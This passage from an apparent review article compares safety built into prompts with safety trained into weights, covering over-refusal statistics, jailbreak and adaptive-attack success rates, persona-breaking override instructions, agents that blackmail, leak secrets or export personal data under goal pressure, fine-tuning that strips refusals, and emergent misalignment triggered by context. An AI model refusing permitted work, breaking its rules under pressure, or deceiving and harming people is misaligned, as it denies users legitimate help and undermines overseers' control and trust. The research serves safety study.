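In one failure, a user asked for a farewell scene in which a shape-shifting creature wraps a friend in its tendrils, and specified that the embrace was consensual. After supervised training, the 8B model reasoned that it should write the story, then replied that it couldn't help. After preference training, it wrote the scene. Supervised training had apparently made a refusal likely at the start of the answer even when the model had reasoned that it should comply, as one might expect if tuning mostly changes the first few tokens.

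The trained behaviour carried over to other tests. On MaliciousEducator, which supplied no training data, the 14B model's rate of safe responses to harmful requests rose from 0.022 to 0.867. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the attack success rate fell from 63% to 41% for the 8B model and from 60% to 33% for the 14B model. Both models still answered more than 95% of the harmless but alarming-sounding questions in XSTest, so the over-refusal was mostly limited to harmless requests that closely resemble disguised harmful ones.

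The automated attacks came from two searches that adapt an attack's wording to the model under test, with about 12 attempts for each of 100 harmful tasks. Against the 8B model, supervised training cut one search's success rate from 76% to 51% and the other's from 84% to 58%. Against the 14B model, it cut the rates from 54% to 28% and from 82% to 58%. Wang and colleagues report no such searches against a model with the guideline in its prompt, so the experiment doesn't show whether a prompt or training protects better against an attacker who adapts.

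### A policy that worked better in the weights

Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyAlign*, obtained the opposite ranking. They started from a safety policy supplied in advance, so the model had no guideline to write. A strong language model wrote requests that would break the policy, and the program kept those on which the policy most changed the behaviour of the model in training. For each request x, that model wrote an answer $y_0$ without the policy and an answer $y_C$ with it, and the program computed

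$$s(x) = \bar{\ell}_\theta(y_0 \mid x) - \bar{\ell}_\theta(y_C \mid x),$$

where $\bar{\ell}_\theta$ is the average log-probability per token that the model gives an answer when it can't see the policy. A high score means that the model would rarely write the policy's answer on its own, so there is much to learn.

Training is a form of prompt distillation. The student model answers without the policy, and a teacher, which is a copy of the model with the policy in its prompt, assigns probabilities to each next token along that answer. The loss is

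$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid C, x, y_{<t})\big),$$

where C is the policy and $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far.

Askell and colleagues had put the two distributions the other way round and used text from a large collection. Both losses are zero when student and teacher match, but they penalise mismatches differently. Suppose the student opens with "Sure" half the time and otherwise with "Sorry", while the teacher opens with "Sure" only 1% of the time. The older loss is 0.64 at that token and the new one is 1.61, so the new loss penalises the student more for writing something the teacher would almost never write. The student also trains on its own answers, so training corrects the mistakes it actually makes.

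Each cell in the table gives the average success rate of harmful requests on four benchmarks, followed by the share of XSTest's harmless questions that the model fully answered, both as percentages.

| Tuned model | Untreated | Policy in the prompt | Trained on sample answers | PolicyAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 19.3 / 92.0 | 8.2 / 68.8 | 5.6 / 73.2 | 4.7 / 90.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.5 / 94.4 | 19.3 / 85.2 | 8.0 / 81.6 | 7.0 / 88.8 |
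| Qwen2.5 14B | 23.9 / 96.4 | 7.5 / 82.4 | 3.7 / 80.0 | 3.0 / 90.4 |

PolicyAlign beat the prompted policy on both measures for every model. The prompt caused a lot of over-refusal, most of all in the small Llama model, which stopped answering nearly a quarter of the harmless questions. Ordinary supervised training also prevented more harmful answers than the prompt did, but the models trained this way refused about as many harmless questions as the prompted models, or more. This training lowered Qwen2.5 7B's score on a mathematics test from 53.4% to 40.4%, while the score after PolicyAlign was 54.2%.

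A student can outperform the prompted model it learns from. With the policy in its prompt, Qwen2.5 7B complied with fewer than 0.4% of openly harmful requests but with 33% of the disguised ones in WildJailbreak. Training on cases that the teacher handled well may have given the student a general tendency to refuse harmful requests, which worked better on disguised requests than the policy text did. The teacher also improved during training, because Wu and colleagues updated it at every step to a running average of the student's weights. After 50 steps, the original weights made up only about 60% of that average.

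The selection of training requests explains only part of the improvement. On WildJailbreak, the success rate was 33% with the prompt, 26% when Wu and colleagues trained on randomly picked requests, and 12% when they used their filter to pick them.

The two studies measured over-refusal on different requests. SGASA's training increased over-refusal mostly on harmless requests written to look like disguised attacks, and very little on XSTest. Wu and colleagues report only XSTest for general safety, so PolicyAlign could also over-refuse harmless requests that look more like attacks. In finance, where they also tested ordinary requests, PolicyAlign kept compliance at 99.3%, while training on sample answers cut it from 99.9% to 85.6%. This suggests that much of the over-refusal comes from the training method and isn't an unavoidable result of putting a policy in the weights.

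### One constitution in two model families

Results depend on the model as well as the method. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) used nearly the same loss as PolicyAlign, with a fixed teacher. They wrote 12 versions of a short first-person constitution, with statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", and gave them to two Qwen and two Gemma models with 9 to 31 billion parameters.

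The trait comes from a proposal by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill. An AI system with bad goals might accept a modest payment for cooperating with people if it disliked gambling for greater power. The constitutions specify how strong this dislike should be. A gamble X is worth the sure sum

$$\mathrm{CE}(X) = -\frac{1}{\alpha} \ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\alpha X}\big],$$

with α = 0.01 per dollar. A coin flip for $100 is then worth about $38, so the model should prefer a sure $40. A 75% chance of $600 is worth about $138, so the model should choose it over a sure $5.

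All four models followed the constitution about equally well when it was in the prompt. After training, the Gemma models nearly matched their prompted versions, but the Qwen models improved much less. Gemma changed little during about the first two million tokens of training and then improved quickly, so a developer who stopped early might have concluded that the method didn't work.

The ranking changed when the researchers altered the form of the question, for example by hiding the choice inside a larger task or replacing percentages with words such as "likely". On these questions, the best trained version of each Qwen model beat the same model with the constitution in its prompt. Selecting the best of 12 versions inflates the trained models' results, but they still show that a prompt's lead on one kind of test may not extend to another.

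Training also had side effects. All four models became more inclined to prefer immediate rewards, although none of the constitutions included this preference. The larger Gemma model became too cautious on questions that tested whether it had learned the right degree of risk aversion. Attitudes to money are very different from refusing harmful requests, so these results help show how well principles transfer into weights but provide little direct evidence about safety.

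### Instructions to drop the role

A developer who puts principles in a system prompt also has to worry about users who tell the model to ignore them. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Open Character Training* with 11 personas, including sarcastic, poetic, loving and deliberately harmful ones. They wrote roughly ten first-person statements for each persona and used instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B.

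Their training has two stages. In the first, called distillation, a separate model, GLM 4.5 Air, answers questions with the persona's statements in its prompt. The model in training answers the same questions as it normally would, and preference training makes the in-character answers more likely than the ordinary ones. In the second stage, the model writes about itself. It produces 10,000 reflections, such as diary entries and encyclopedia-style biographies, and 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself, and the researchers train it on them. The relaxed version of Llama, for example, wrote that its name stood for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". Such details go beyond the original statements, so the model is partly learning from a character description it wrote itself.

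To test the personas, Maiya and colleagues added one of eight instructions to each of 500 ordinary requests. One told the model to ignore any role-play and respond in a way true to its "real identity", and another asked for a neutral tone. They then tested whether a classifier could identify the persona from the answer. Personas set by system prompts broke down most easily, and the models often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. Activation steering held up much better in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen. The two-stage training did best on average, ahead of distillation alone.

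In another test, the conversation began with an ordinary answer from the untrained model. The user then wrote "Tell me more", and the trained model continued. The table shows how well the classifier identified the intended persona in this second answer, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Distillation and self-written texts | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

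The first answer moves the model back towards its old manner, much as an ordinary or harmful opening affects the rest of an answer. Training on self-written texts made the models far less sensitive to this. The test covers only a short, two-turn conversation, and its published scores don't include system prompts or steering.

A judge model also rated the trained models' answers more coherent than the prompted models' answers 89% of the time for Llama, 93% for Qwen and 57% for Gemma. Steered models sometimes exaggerated the persona until the text stopped making sense, and the researchers had to set the steering strength by hand, at 0.7 for Llama and 525 for Gemma.

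These results don't measure harm. When a user asked where to buy steroids, versions of Llama trained on five of the personas all declined, each in its own style. The refusals came from Meta's earlier tuning, and the personas mainly changed the tone. It is also unclear whether a persona should persist under these instructions. A user who asks a sarcastic assistant for a neutral tone should probably get one, and a prompted model that complies is following instructions well. The same persistence would be valuable in a safety rule but dangerous in the harmful persona, which hides bad advice in helpful-sounding answers and was one of the 11 personas included in the averages.

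The comparison is also uneven, because the prompted models received only the written statements, while the trained models also learned from thousands of answers by GLM 4.5 Air and from their own reflections. Some of the trained models' advantage may come from this extra material. Including a few of the reflections in the prompt would have made the comparison fairer.

### Training a model to use principles in its prompt

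Developers can also keep the principles in the prompt and train the model to apply them better. This suits companies that need different rules for a children's tutor and a medical assistant and don't want to retrain the model whenever a rule changes. Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) developed such a method in *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, building on Reflect, their earlier procedure for reviewing finished answers.

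In a single response, a model trained with Reflect-Reasoning writes a draft, checks whether the draft could follow the principles better, and either keeps it or writes a critique and a revision. In one example, the draft bluntly refuses to help a user promote a separatist cause, and the revision still declines but suggests lawful ways to campaign.

In the first of two training phases, GPT-4.1 reviews and revises the model's drafts under 8 to 15 principles, drawn at random from a pool of 125, and the model learns to imitate the full sequence. In the second, reinforcement learning rewards drafts that a judge prefers to those of the original model, and revisions that the judge prefers to the drafts. Without the comparison with the original model, the model could earn reward by writing poor drafts and then fixing them. Constantly changing the principles encourages the model to learn how to apply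 a list of rules, not just memorise one.

Bell and colleagues tested five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on principles that had not appeared in training. Claude Opus 4.8 judged which answer followed the principles better, and a tie counted as half a win. The trained models won 82.5% to 94.7% of comparisons with the original models when the originals had the principles as a system prompt, and 66.8% to 86.9% when the originals used prompted reflection.

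| Model | Win rate over prompted reflection (%) | Win rate when both revised (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 66.8 | 55.0 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 84.5 | 58.6 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 82.2 | 64.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 77.0 | 76.9 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 86.9 | 82.9 |

The last column helps to separate better reasoning from more frequent revision. The trained models revised about 97% of their drafts, while untrained Qwen revised only 21%. For the two Olmo models, most of the advantage disappeared when both the trained and untrained versions revised, so training mainly made them revise more often. A simple prompt that always required a revision might have achieved much of the same gain. Mistral and Tulu kept nearly all of their advantage, which suggests that their revisions had improved.

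People broadly agreed with the judge, Claude. In a check with 162 annotators, the majority preferred the trained model's answer in 85% of comparisons, while Claude preferred it in 91%. The trained models' final answers were about twice as long as those from prompted reflection, which could sway any judge. But the win rates changed little when Bell and colleagues limited how much longer the trained model's answer could be. The trained models used about 60% as many tokens in total as prompted reflection, because they did the whole review in one pass.

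The benefits were smaller outside the subjects used in training. On financial questions, the trained Qwen won 57% of comparisons with prompted reflection, and the trained Mistral did about as well as Mistral with its own system prompt. Some models did worse on legal questions, but the researchers doubted their judge's reliability in that area, and human annotators preferred the trained model there.

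Bell and colleagues also trained Olmo 3 7B with Constitutional AI, which fixes the principles during training, and then tested it on the new principles. Reflect-Reasoning won 77% of comparisons with this model, whether or not the model had the new principles in its prompt. On financial questions, adding them to the Constitutional AI model's prompt cut Reflect-Reasoning's win rate from 79% to 59%. So a model trained on one set of principles can still benefit from others in its prompt.

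The training improved reasoning about principles but made almost no difference on harmful requests. Tulu's attack success rate on HarmBench was 7.5% both before and after training. A system prompt with four safety principles lowered it to 2.5% for the original model and 2.8% for the trained one. The trained models did refuse more constructively. Across all five models, 91% of their refusals offered an alternative based on the principles, compared with 66% for the system prompt alone.

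A more serious problem appeared on BBQ, a test of bias. Only some BBQ questions include enough information to identify the right person. With principles against stereotyping in its prompt, the original model correctly answered 49% of the questions with this information. With the same prompt, the trained model answered only 5% correctly, because it nearly always chose "unknown". It seems to have applied the principles so broadly that it ignored the information in the question. Without any principles in the prompt, the trained model answered 80% correctly, so the problem came from combining the training with the prompt. A developer who tests a trained model and a new prompt separately could easily miss a failure like this.

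### Would pretrained models behave the same way?

SGASA, PolicyAlign, Open Character Training and Reflect-Reasoning all start from tuned models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. These models can already refuse requests, so training only has to change when they refuse.

The older evidence on pretrained models is also mixed. Askell and colleagues distilled the prompt into the model using general text, and found that the prompt itself worked slightly better. SELF-ALIGN trained the model on full answers to user requests, and there training worked better than the prompt. As with the tuned models, the result may depend more on what the model is trained to copy than on whether the principles are in the prompt or the weights.

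Model size could also change the ranking. In Wang and colleagues' results, larger models made better use of the same guidelines, so the largest current models might follow a written policy more reliably than any model in these experiments. They might also learn it better in training, but this is hard to predict, since the Gemma and Qwen models responded almost identically to the same prompt but learned very different amounts from it.

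## Whether safe behaviour survives long conversations, conflicts and later training

Most of the comparisons between prompts and weights so far used conversations of one or two turns. A working assistant may talk to someone for hours, receive a task that conflicts with its safety rules, or go through more training after its developers have tested it. Researchers have studied all three situations, though more often with rules about style than rules about harm.

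### Eight rounds with a system prompt

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of the same chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds. Each copy had its own system prompt, and one played the user.

1. The copy under test received an instruction such as "Always reply in French."
2. After the conversation, the researchers went back to each round, replaced the user's message with a test question (for French, what to do in London as a tourist), and had the copy answer.
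3. A short program scored the answer from 0 to 1. For French, the score was a language detector's confidence that the text was French.

One test of whether models keep following their system prompts used 100 prompts in five categories: languages, characters, answer formats, facts to remember and multiple-choice answers. None of these concerns safety. Across 200 conversations between two copies of Llama-2-70B-Chat, each copy followed its own prompt less and less and gradually began to follow the other's instructions. GPT-3.5 also drifted from its prompt.

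Li and colleagues suspected that the model was paying less attention to the prompt. When an attention head processes token t, the prompt's share of its attention is

$$\pi(t) = \sum_{i \in \text{prompt}} \alpha_{t,i},$$

where $\alpha_{t,i}$ is the weight on token i. In Petrov and colleagues' formula for a prefix, this share determines how far the prefix can move the head's output. If attention spread evenly over all the text, the share of a 100-token prompt would fall smoothly from 10% at 1,000 tokens to 1% at 10,000. In Llama-2-7B, the share instead stayed almost level while the model wrote an answer and dropped sharply from one turn to the next.

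Their explanation is geometric. In a simplified model, they prove that the vectors for text the model generates stay within a narrow cone, while vectors for user text can point in new directions and widen it. They offer the idea that fading attention causes drift as a hypothesis, since they had only seen the two occur together. In their tests, boosting attention to the system prompt as the model writes gave a better balance between obedience and general performance than repeating the prompt before each user message. This result supports the hypothesis but doesn't prove it, because the boost might work even if fading attention had not caused the drift.

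### Longer conversations and newer models

Later work mostly confirms that models follow instructions less well as conversations get longer. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites a study by Robinette and colleagues in which compliance fell with conversation length across several model architectures. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models in 50-turn conversations, in which a simulated user stated rules taken from real chats, such as a ban on pronouns. With a single rule given at the start, average accuracy fell by 26% between the first turn and the last. When the user added more rules during the conversation, up to three in total, it fell by 63%. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost up to 12% with a single rule and 40% when rules accumulated.

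When the user replaced the old rule with a new one, accuracy returned to its first-turn level, even at turn 41, but then fell faster than it had at the beginning. The models could therefore still follow a rule they had just read late in a conversation, which is a good reason to repeat important instructions.

During long conversations, models may stop following prohibitions sooner than requirements. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested 12 models in a simulated software debugging session. In the second turn, each model read a policy file with three rules about what every answer must contain and five about what it must not. With the descriptions of 20 extra tools also in its context, Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points 73% of the time at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but it always included a required incident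 number. Three of the four models with detailed results followed prohibitions less over time but kept following requirements. The fourth, Gemma 4 31B, broke almost no rules at any point, and Gamage could not establish why.

All eight rules concerned formatting and style, and Gamage leaves security rules to a later experiment. The finding would matter a great deal if it held for safety rules, because most of them are prohibitions. The comparison may also exaggerate the difference. A required number appears in all the model's earlier answers, so the model can copy it, but obeying a ban leaves nothing to copy. The scored answer was also a detailed incident report, a kind of document that people fill with bullet points.

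*Models Recall What They Violate* (2026) found that models could restate rules on request and still break them, so a model that breaks a rule may not have forgotten it. An assistant's ability to repeat its instructions is therefore weak evidence that it will follow them.

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, dispute the idea that drift keeps growing. At each turn t, they measured the KL divergence $D_t$ between a model's next-token probabilities and those of GPT-4.1, which served as a reference. They then fitted

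$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + b\,D_t + \text{noise}.$$

If b is negative, a large divergence tends to shrink, and the series settles around −a/b. For Llama 3.1 8B, this level was 20.4, and it fell to 17.6 when the researchers restated the user's goal at turns 4 and 7. But the conversations were short, and a short, noisy series often gives a negative b even when it has no tendency to return to a stable level. Drift could also level off at a point where the model often breaks its rules. The finding about reminders is more useful, and it agrees with what happened when users in *SEQUOR* stated a new rule.

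### What a model drifts back to

When a prompt's effect fades, the model returns to whatever behaviour it had before. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) gave seven tuned models the roles of fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000, and held conversations of more than 100 rounds. They cut each conversation at ten evenly spaced points, added test questions, and compared the answers with those of the same model without a role.

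The roles faded, especially when the user asked for help with ordinary tasks, and the answers came to resemble those of the model without a role. Models playing a character at first complied with more of the harmful requests in XSTest than models without a role did, but their refusal rate rose towards that of models without a role as the conversation went on. In conversations about the character's life and tastes, they also refused more harmless requests.

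Drift made these models safer because the prompt had been pulling them away from their safety training. If the safety comes from the prompt, drift should make the model less safe. A pretrained model given URIAL's rules has no trained refusals to rely on when the prompt's influence fades. This is a prediction, since none of these studies tests such a model in a long conversation, but URIAL's poor scores on the second turn of MT-Bench are consistent with it.

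Trained behaviour also drifts. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes simulated conversations in which models' activations moved away from those typical of the trained assistant, although no one was trying to break the models' rules. The activations moved furthest in conversations about therapy and philosophy. The drift in therapy conversations is a concern because people are likely to bring personal troubles to them.

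*Point of Order* (2025) directly compares prompting and fine-tuning in models that imitate speakers at public meetings. It measured how well a classifier could identify the speaker early and late in a long simulation. The score changed by 0.128 on average for prompted models and 0.080 for fine-tuned ones, and the fine-tuned models were steadier in 12 of 18 matched comparisons. The fine-tuned models often became easier to recognise as the meeting went on, perhaps because a longer transcript looks more like their training data. Open Character Training also favoured fine-tuning over prompting, in much shorter conversations. Both studies measured character and style, so it is uncertain whether trained refusals outlast prompted ones by a similar margin.

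### When a rule gets in the way of the task

An agent may stop following its safety rules when they conflict with its goals. Anthropic's 2025 Agentic Misalignment simulations put agents in situations where they could blackmail someone or leak secrets. Adding explicit prohibitions to the agents' instructions, including one against endangering people, made harmful acts less common but did not eliminate them. Newer models can still fail the test, as Qwen3.6 27B usually did before its SIGMA training.

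Other experiments test whether agents follow the system prompt when other text in the context conflicts with it. In *Technical Report* (2025), Arike and colleagues had agents run an investment fund, instructed them in the system prompt to maximise profit, and used news and messages to pressure them to cut emissions. All the agents drifted towards cutting emissions. A firmer system prompt, with profit as their "one and only goal", reduced the drift considerably.

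Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated this with newer models in *Inherited Goal Drift*. They scored an agent that had invested the whole fund from 0 (all the money in the right stocks) to 1 (all in the wrong ones). Over 30 steps of pressure, the older GPT-4o-mini drifted, but every newer model stayed close to 0.

The newer models then took over a fund that GPT-4o-mini had already steered away from its goal. The system prompt still stated the right goal, but Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning usually seemed to identify the goal but struggled to pursue it. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently corrected the fund. In a harder version, where the goal changed partway through, only GPT-5.1 did. A model may therefore continue bad behaviour that it would not have started, as can also happen when someone writes the opening of a harmful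 answer for a tuned model.

GPT-5 mini did much worse in a test with computer code. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave agents a series of 12 programming requests and a rule in the system prompt that favoured one value over another. In one setting, the rule was to make payment software faster by skipping a repeated security check, while comments in the code gave reasons to keep the check. GPT-5 mini obeyed at first, but by the ninth request it was breaking the rule in all ten runs. When the rule was to keep the check and the comments gave reasons to favour speed, it rarely broke the rule.

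The same happened with privacy. When told to export user records without anonymising them, GPT-5 mini complied if the code contained no objections, but almost always disobeyed if there were objections in the comments. A model evidently keeps following a prompt for longer if the prompt agrees with what the model learned in training, and the profit goal in the investment test may not have conflicted with any strongly trained value.

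This is partly good news for safety, because the rules that agents broke were mostly ones that called for careless behaviour. But Grok Code Fast 1 also broke its privacy rule under pressure and exported personal data. An attacker who can add comments to a project could also invent a security problem to make an agent disobey legitimate instructions.

### Ordinary training can remove refusals

In 2023, Qi and colleagues showed that later training can easily undo safety tuning. Fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples was enough to compromise a tuned model's safety. Fine-tuning on common, harmless instruction data could also weaken it, even when the developer didn't intend this.

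Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, asked whether the wording of the refusals affects how long they last. They trained three pretrained models on 9,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful ones, and varied the replies to the harmful ones:

- stock refusals, chosen at random from a fixed list;
- the usual replies of an instruction-tuned version of the same model;
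- replies from that tuned version after an instruction to "Analyze how and why this instruction is harmful", with two light jailbreaking steps to keep it from falling back on a stock refusal.

Each model was then trained on 10,000 additional ordinary instructions. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, before and after this second round.

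| Replies in the safety training | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusals | 49.3 → 74.8 | 23.9 → 86.5 | 41.9 → 79.8 |
| Tuned model's usual replies | 46.5 → 63.8 | 18.3 → 73.2 | 37.7 → 68.7 |
| Explanations of the harm | 28.8 → 58.7 | 10.5 → 70.1 | 35.1 → 60.6 |

Stock refusals left the models least safe after the second round, and explanations left them safest. But much of that advantage was there from the beginning. Qwen's rate of harmful answers rose by 30 points when it had been trained on explanations and by 26 when it had been trained on stock refusals. Explanations clearly limited the rise only in Llama, where it was 26 points, compared with 38 for stock refusals. With every kind of reply, all three models ended up answering more than half of the requests harmfully.

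Zhang and colleagues argue that a model learns a stock refusal as a habit with little connection to the meaning of the request. Their models learned a stock refusal about as quickly as an unrelated fixed sentence. For the same four harmful requests, the gradient (the size of the change training would make to the model) was eight times as large for a stock refusal as for an explanation.

They also measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the original model would seem to be choosing from at each step. For Mistral, it was 30.0 after training on stock refusals and 2.8 after training on explanations. Within each of the three settings, lower perplexity was associated with a smaller later loss, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.67. The correlation fell to 0.28 when they pooled the results, so perplexity is at best a rough guide to the later loss.

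Training a model to recover from a harmful opening, which Qi and colleagues had proposed as a fix for shallow refusals, did not help here. Adding it to explanations led to final rates of 69%, 74% and 79%, all higher than with explanations alone.

The most worrying result came from models that had already been instruction-tuned. Preference training reduced Mistral 7B Instruct's rate of harmful answers to 0.06%, but fine-tuning on 10,000 ordinary instructions then raised it to 75.4%. Choosing more natural and helpful answers for the preference training only lowered this to 71.3%. A nearly perfect score at release is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave after a customer fine-tunes it.

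### Supervised and reinforcement tuning

The type of later training also matters. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) further trained four finished assistants with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics or programming. They trained one version of each by supervised fine-tuning and another by GRPO, with a program to check its answers. They then measured 15 kinds of behaviour, including refusal, truthfulness and willingness to accept shutdown.

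Scores changed by an average of 4.96 percentage points under supervised tuning and 1.53 under reinforcement learning. Of the 60 combinations of model and behaviour, 18 clearly shifted with supervised tuning and 3 with reinforcement learning. The supervised shifts ranged from a loss of 26 points to a gain of 18, and improvements were about as common as declines. So this training mainly made the assistants less predictable, rather than uniformly worse. Safety and behaviours related to human control were among the most affected.

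Adding a KL penalty like the one in RLHF to supervised tuning cut the average shift in two of the models from 4.68 points to 2.29 at the strongest setting. It also reduced some of the improvements.

These assistants changed far less than the models of Zhang and colleagues. Meta and Alibaba had tuned them much more thoroughly than is possible with 1,000 harmful requests, which may have made their safety last longer. Training on mathematics may also disturb refusals less than training on general instructions. Separating these explanations would take an experiment with the same models and tests. The result for reinforcement learning also depends on the reward. A program that checks sums does not reward flattery or deception, but Elcock and colleagues point to other work in which faulty rewards produced both.

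When a model reasons before answering, tests can miss the damage done by harmful fine-tuning. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned two small models on medical advice, varied how much of it was subtly harmful, and tested the models for self-interest, acceptance of human oversight and responses to harmful requests. With reasoning on, Qwen3.5-9B behaved like a version trained only on correct advice even when 75% of its fine-tuning data was harmful, and a difference appeared only at 90%. With reasoning off, the same fine-tuned models gave steadily worse answers as the harmful share grew, and their activations shifted just as steadily.

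Some of the change seemed to stay hidden even when meaningless text replaced the reasoning, so reasoning alone doesn't explain the model's better answers. SIGMA's model also behaved much worse without reasoning, so developers should test models both with and without it.

### What the model read before tuning

If later training can weaken tuned behaviour, it might help to teach good behaviour during pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, varying only the text about AI. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. Two more were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% model-written documents, such as news articles and stories, about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved well in one model's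 documents and badly in the other's.

Each test question offered an aligned and a misaligned action, such as building a successor that serves its developers or one that secretly serves the model. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices before any tuning. The added documents covered the situations in the first set of questions but were not written for the second set.

| Pretraining text | Situations in the documents | Other situations |
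|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 |
| Little about AI | 31 | 22 |
| Added documents about misaligned AI | 51 | 40 |
| Added documents about aligned AI | 9 | 6 |

The good examples had a large effect, which extended to the other situations. But a model that picked at random would score 50%, so 45% doesn't show that ordinary web text had taught the model to prefer misaligned actions. The model may have had no strong preference until the added documents gave it one.

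All the models then went through the same instruction and preference tuning. With a system prompt that asked for a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the model trained on documents about aligned AI made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The documents therefore still had an effect after more than two million tuning conversations. However, the safety data in that tuning mostly concerned misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, so this was not a strong test of whether tuning aimed at the same risks as the documents could replace them.

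After tuning, the model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI also made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary model, which doesn't fit the simple idea that models become what they read. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target during tuning.

If the model is treated as a mixture of authors, the good documents raise the odds that an AI assistant in a text is a safe one, and every later prompt starts from those odds. Adding the documents only in the last 10% of pretraining gave most of the benefit and lowered scores on tests of general ability by at most four points. However, the safety questions were multiple choice, and choosing the right action from two options is easier than taking it as an agent with a task to finish.

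### Good behaviour that depends on the context

Training can also produce a model that behaves well in tests but badly elsewhere. Earlier work found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code could make it praise Nazis or give dangerous advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) examined three ways to prevent it.

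One experiment mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 then gave misaligned answers to the usual questions at most 0.4% and 2.1% of the time, even when insecure code made up 90% of the training data. But when the system prompt required answers formatted as Python strings, models trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22% and 31% of the time, though the questions were still about ordinary subjects. In another experiment, models trained partly on poisonous fish recipes answered normally when asked how to make money, but gave some misaligned answers when asked how to make money in the maritime industry.

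Training on good conversations afterwards worked much better than mixing them in. After 10,000 of these conversations, GPT-4o's rate with the coding prompt was only 0.41%, although this was still about ten times the rate without that prompt. Later training can apparently weaken bad behaviour as well as refusals.

The third method, inoculation prompting, adds a system prompt to the training data that requests the bad behaviour, in the hope that the model won't behave that way without the prompt. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code under the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Afterwards, a harmless system prompt that called the model "maximally truth-seeking" drew misaligned answers from the trained model but not from the original GPT-4.1. In a similar experiment, the training prompt asked for an unexpected character, and the models sometimes adopted that character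 when a new prompt told them never to do so.

These experiments used deliberately bad training data, and most real datasets will contain far less of it. Still, they give a concrete example of what Wolf and colleagues described in theory, where training makes an ill-behaved component rare but the right context brings it back. They also mean that a developer can't assume a model that passed its tests without a system prompt will stay safe when one is added.

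### Results on the five tests

The table sets the evidence against the five tests of durable safety. "Open" marks questions that none of the studies described here has answered.

| Test | Safety from a prompt | Safety from the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Long conversations | Rules about style and format fade within 8 to 50 turns, and reminders help. Open: how long safety rules last in the prompt of a pretrained model. | The trained assistant character also drifts, though fine-tuned characters drifted less than prompted ones. Open: whether trained refusals outlast prompted refusals in the same conversation. |
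| Contrary instructions | Prohibitions made harmful acts by simulated agents less common but did not stop them. Rules that opposed trained values often gave way under pressure. Open: how well a model-written guideline resists attacks that adapt to it. | Trained characters resisted instructions to drop the role better than prompted ones. Adaptive attacks still succeeded on 28% to 58% of harmful tasks against SGASA's trained models. Open: how prompted versions of the same models would do against those attacks. |
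| Unfamiliar requests | Guidelines worked well on disguised requests like those they were written from. URIAL was weaker in Spanish than in English. Open: how prompted pretrained models handle disguised requests. | Safety training carried over to new sets of harmful requests, sometimes with more over-refusal. Contexts that resembled bad training data brought out hidden misalignment. Open: how to find all such contexts before release. |
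| Removal of the prompt | The effect disappears by definition. | SGASA's models kept 60% to 67% of the prompt's benefit, and PolicyAlign's models did better than with the prompt. Open: whether these newer methods work as well on pretrained models. |
| Later training | Anyone with access can put the prompt back. Open: whether it works as well on the changed weights. | After 10,000 ordinary instructions, lightly tuned models gave harmful answers to 59% to 87% of requests. Finished assistants changed much less when trained on mathematics or code, especially by reinforcement learning. Open: whether the largest models keep their safety better. |

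## What deployed systems show

Experiments have left many of these questions open. Companies sometimes explain publicly why an assistant with millions of users went wrong, and these accounts can serve as rough natural experiments because the behaviour changed soon after someone changed the prompt or the training. All the systems involved were already heavily tuned, so none of the incidents tests how well prompts steer a model that has only been pretrained.

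### Grok's changed instructions

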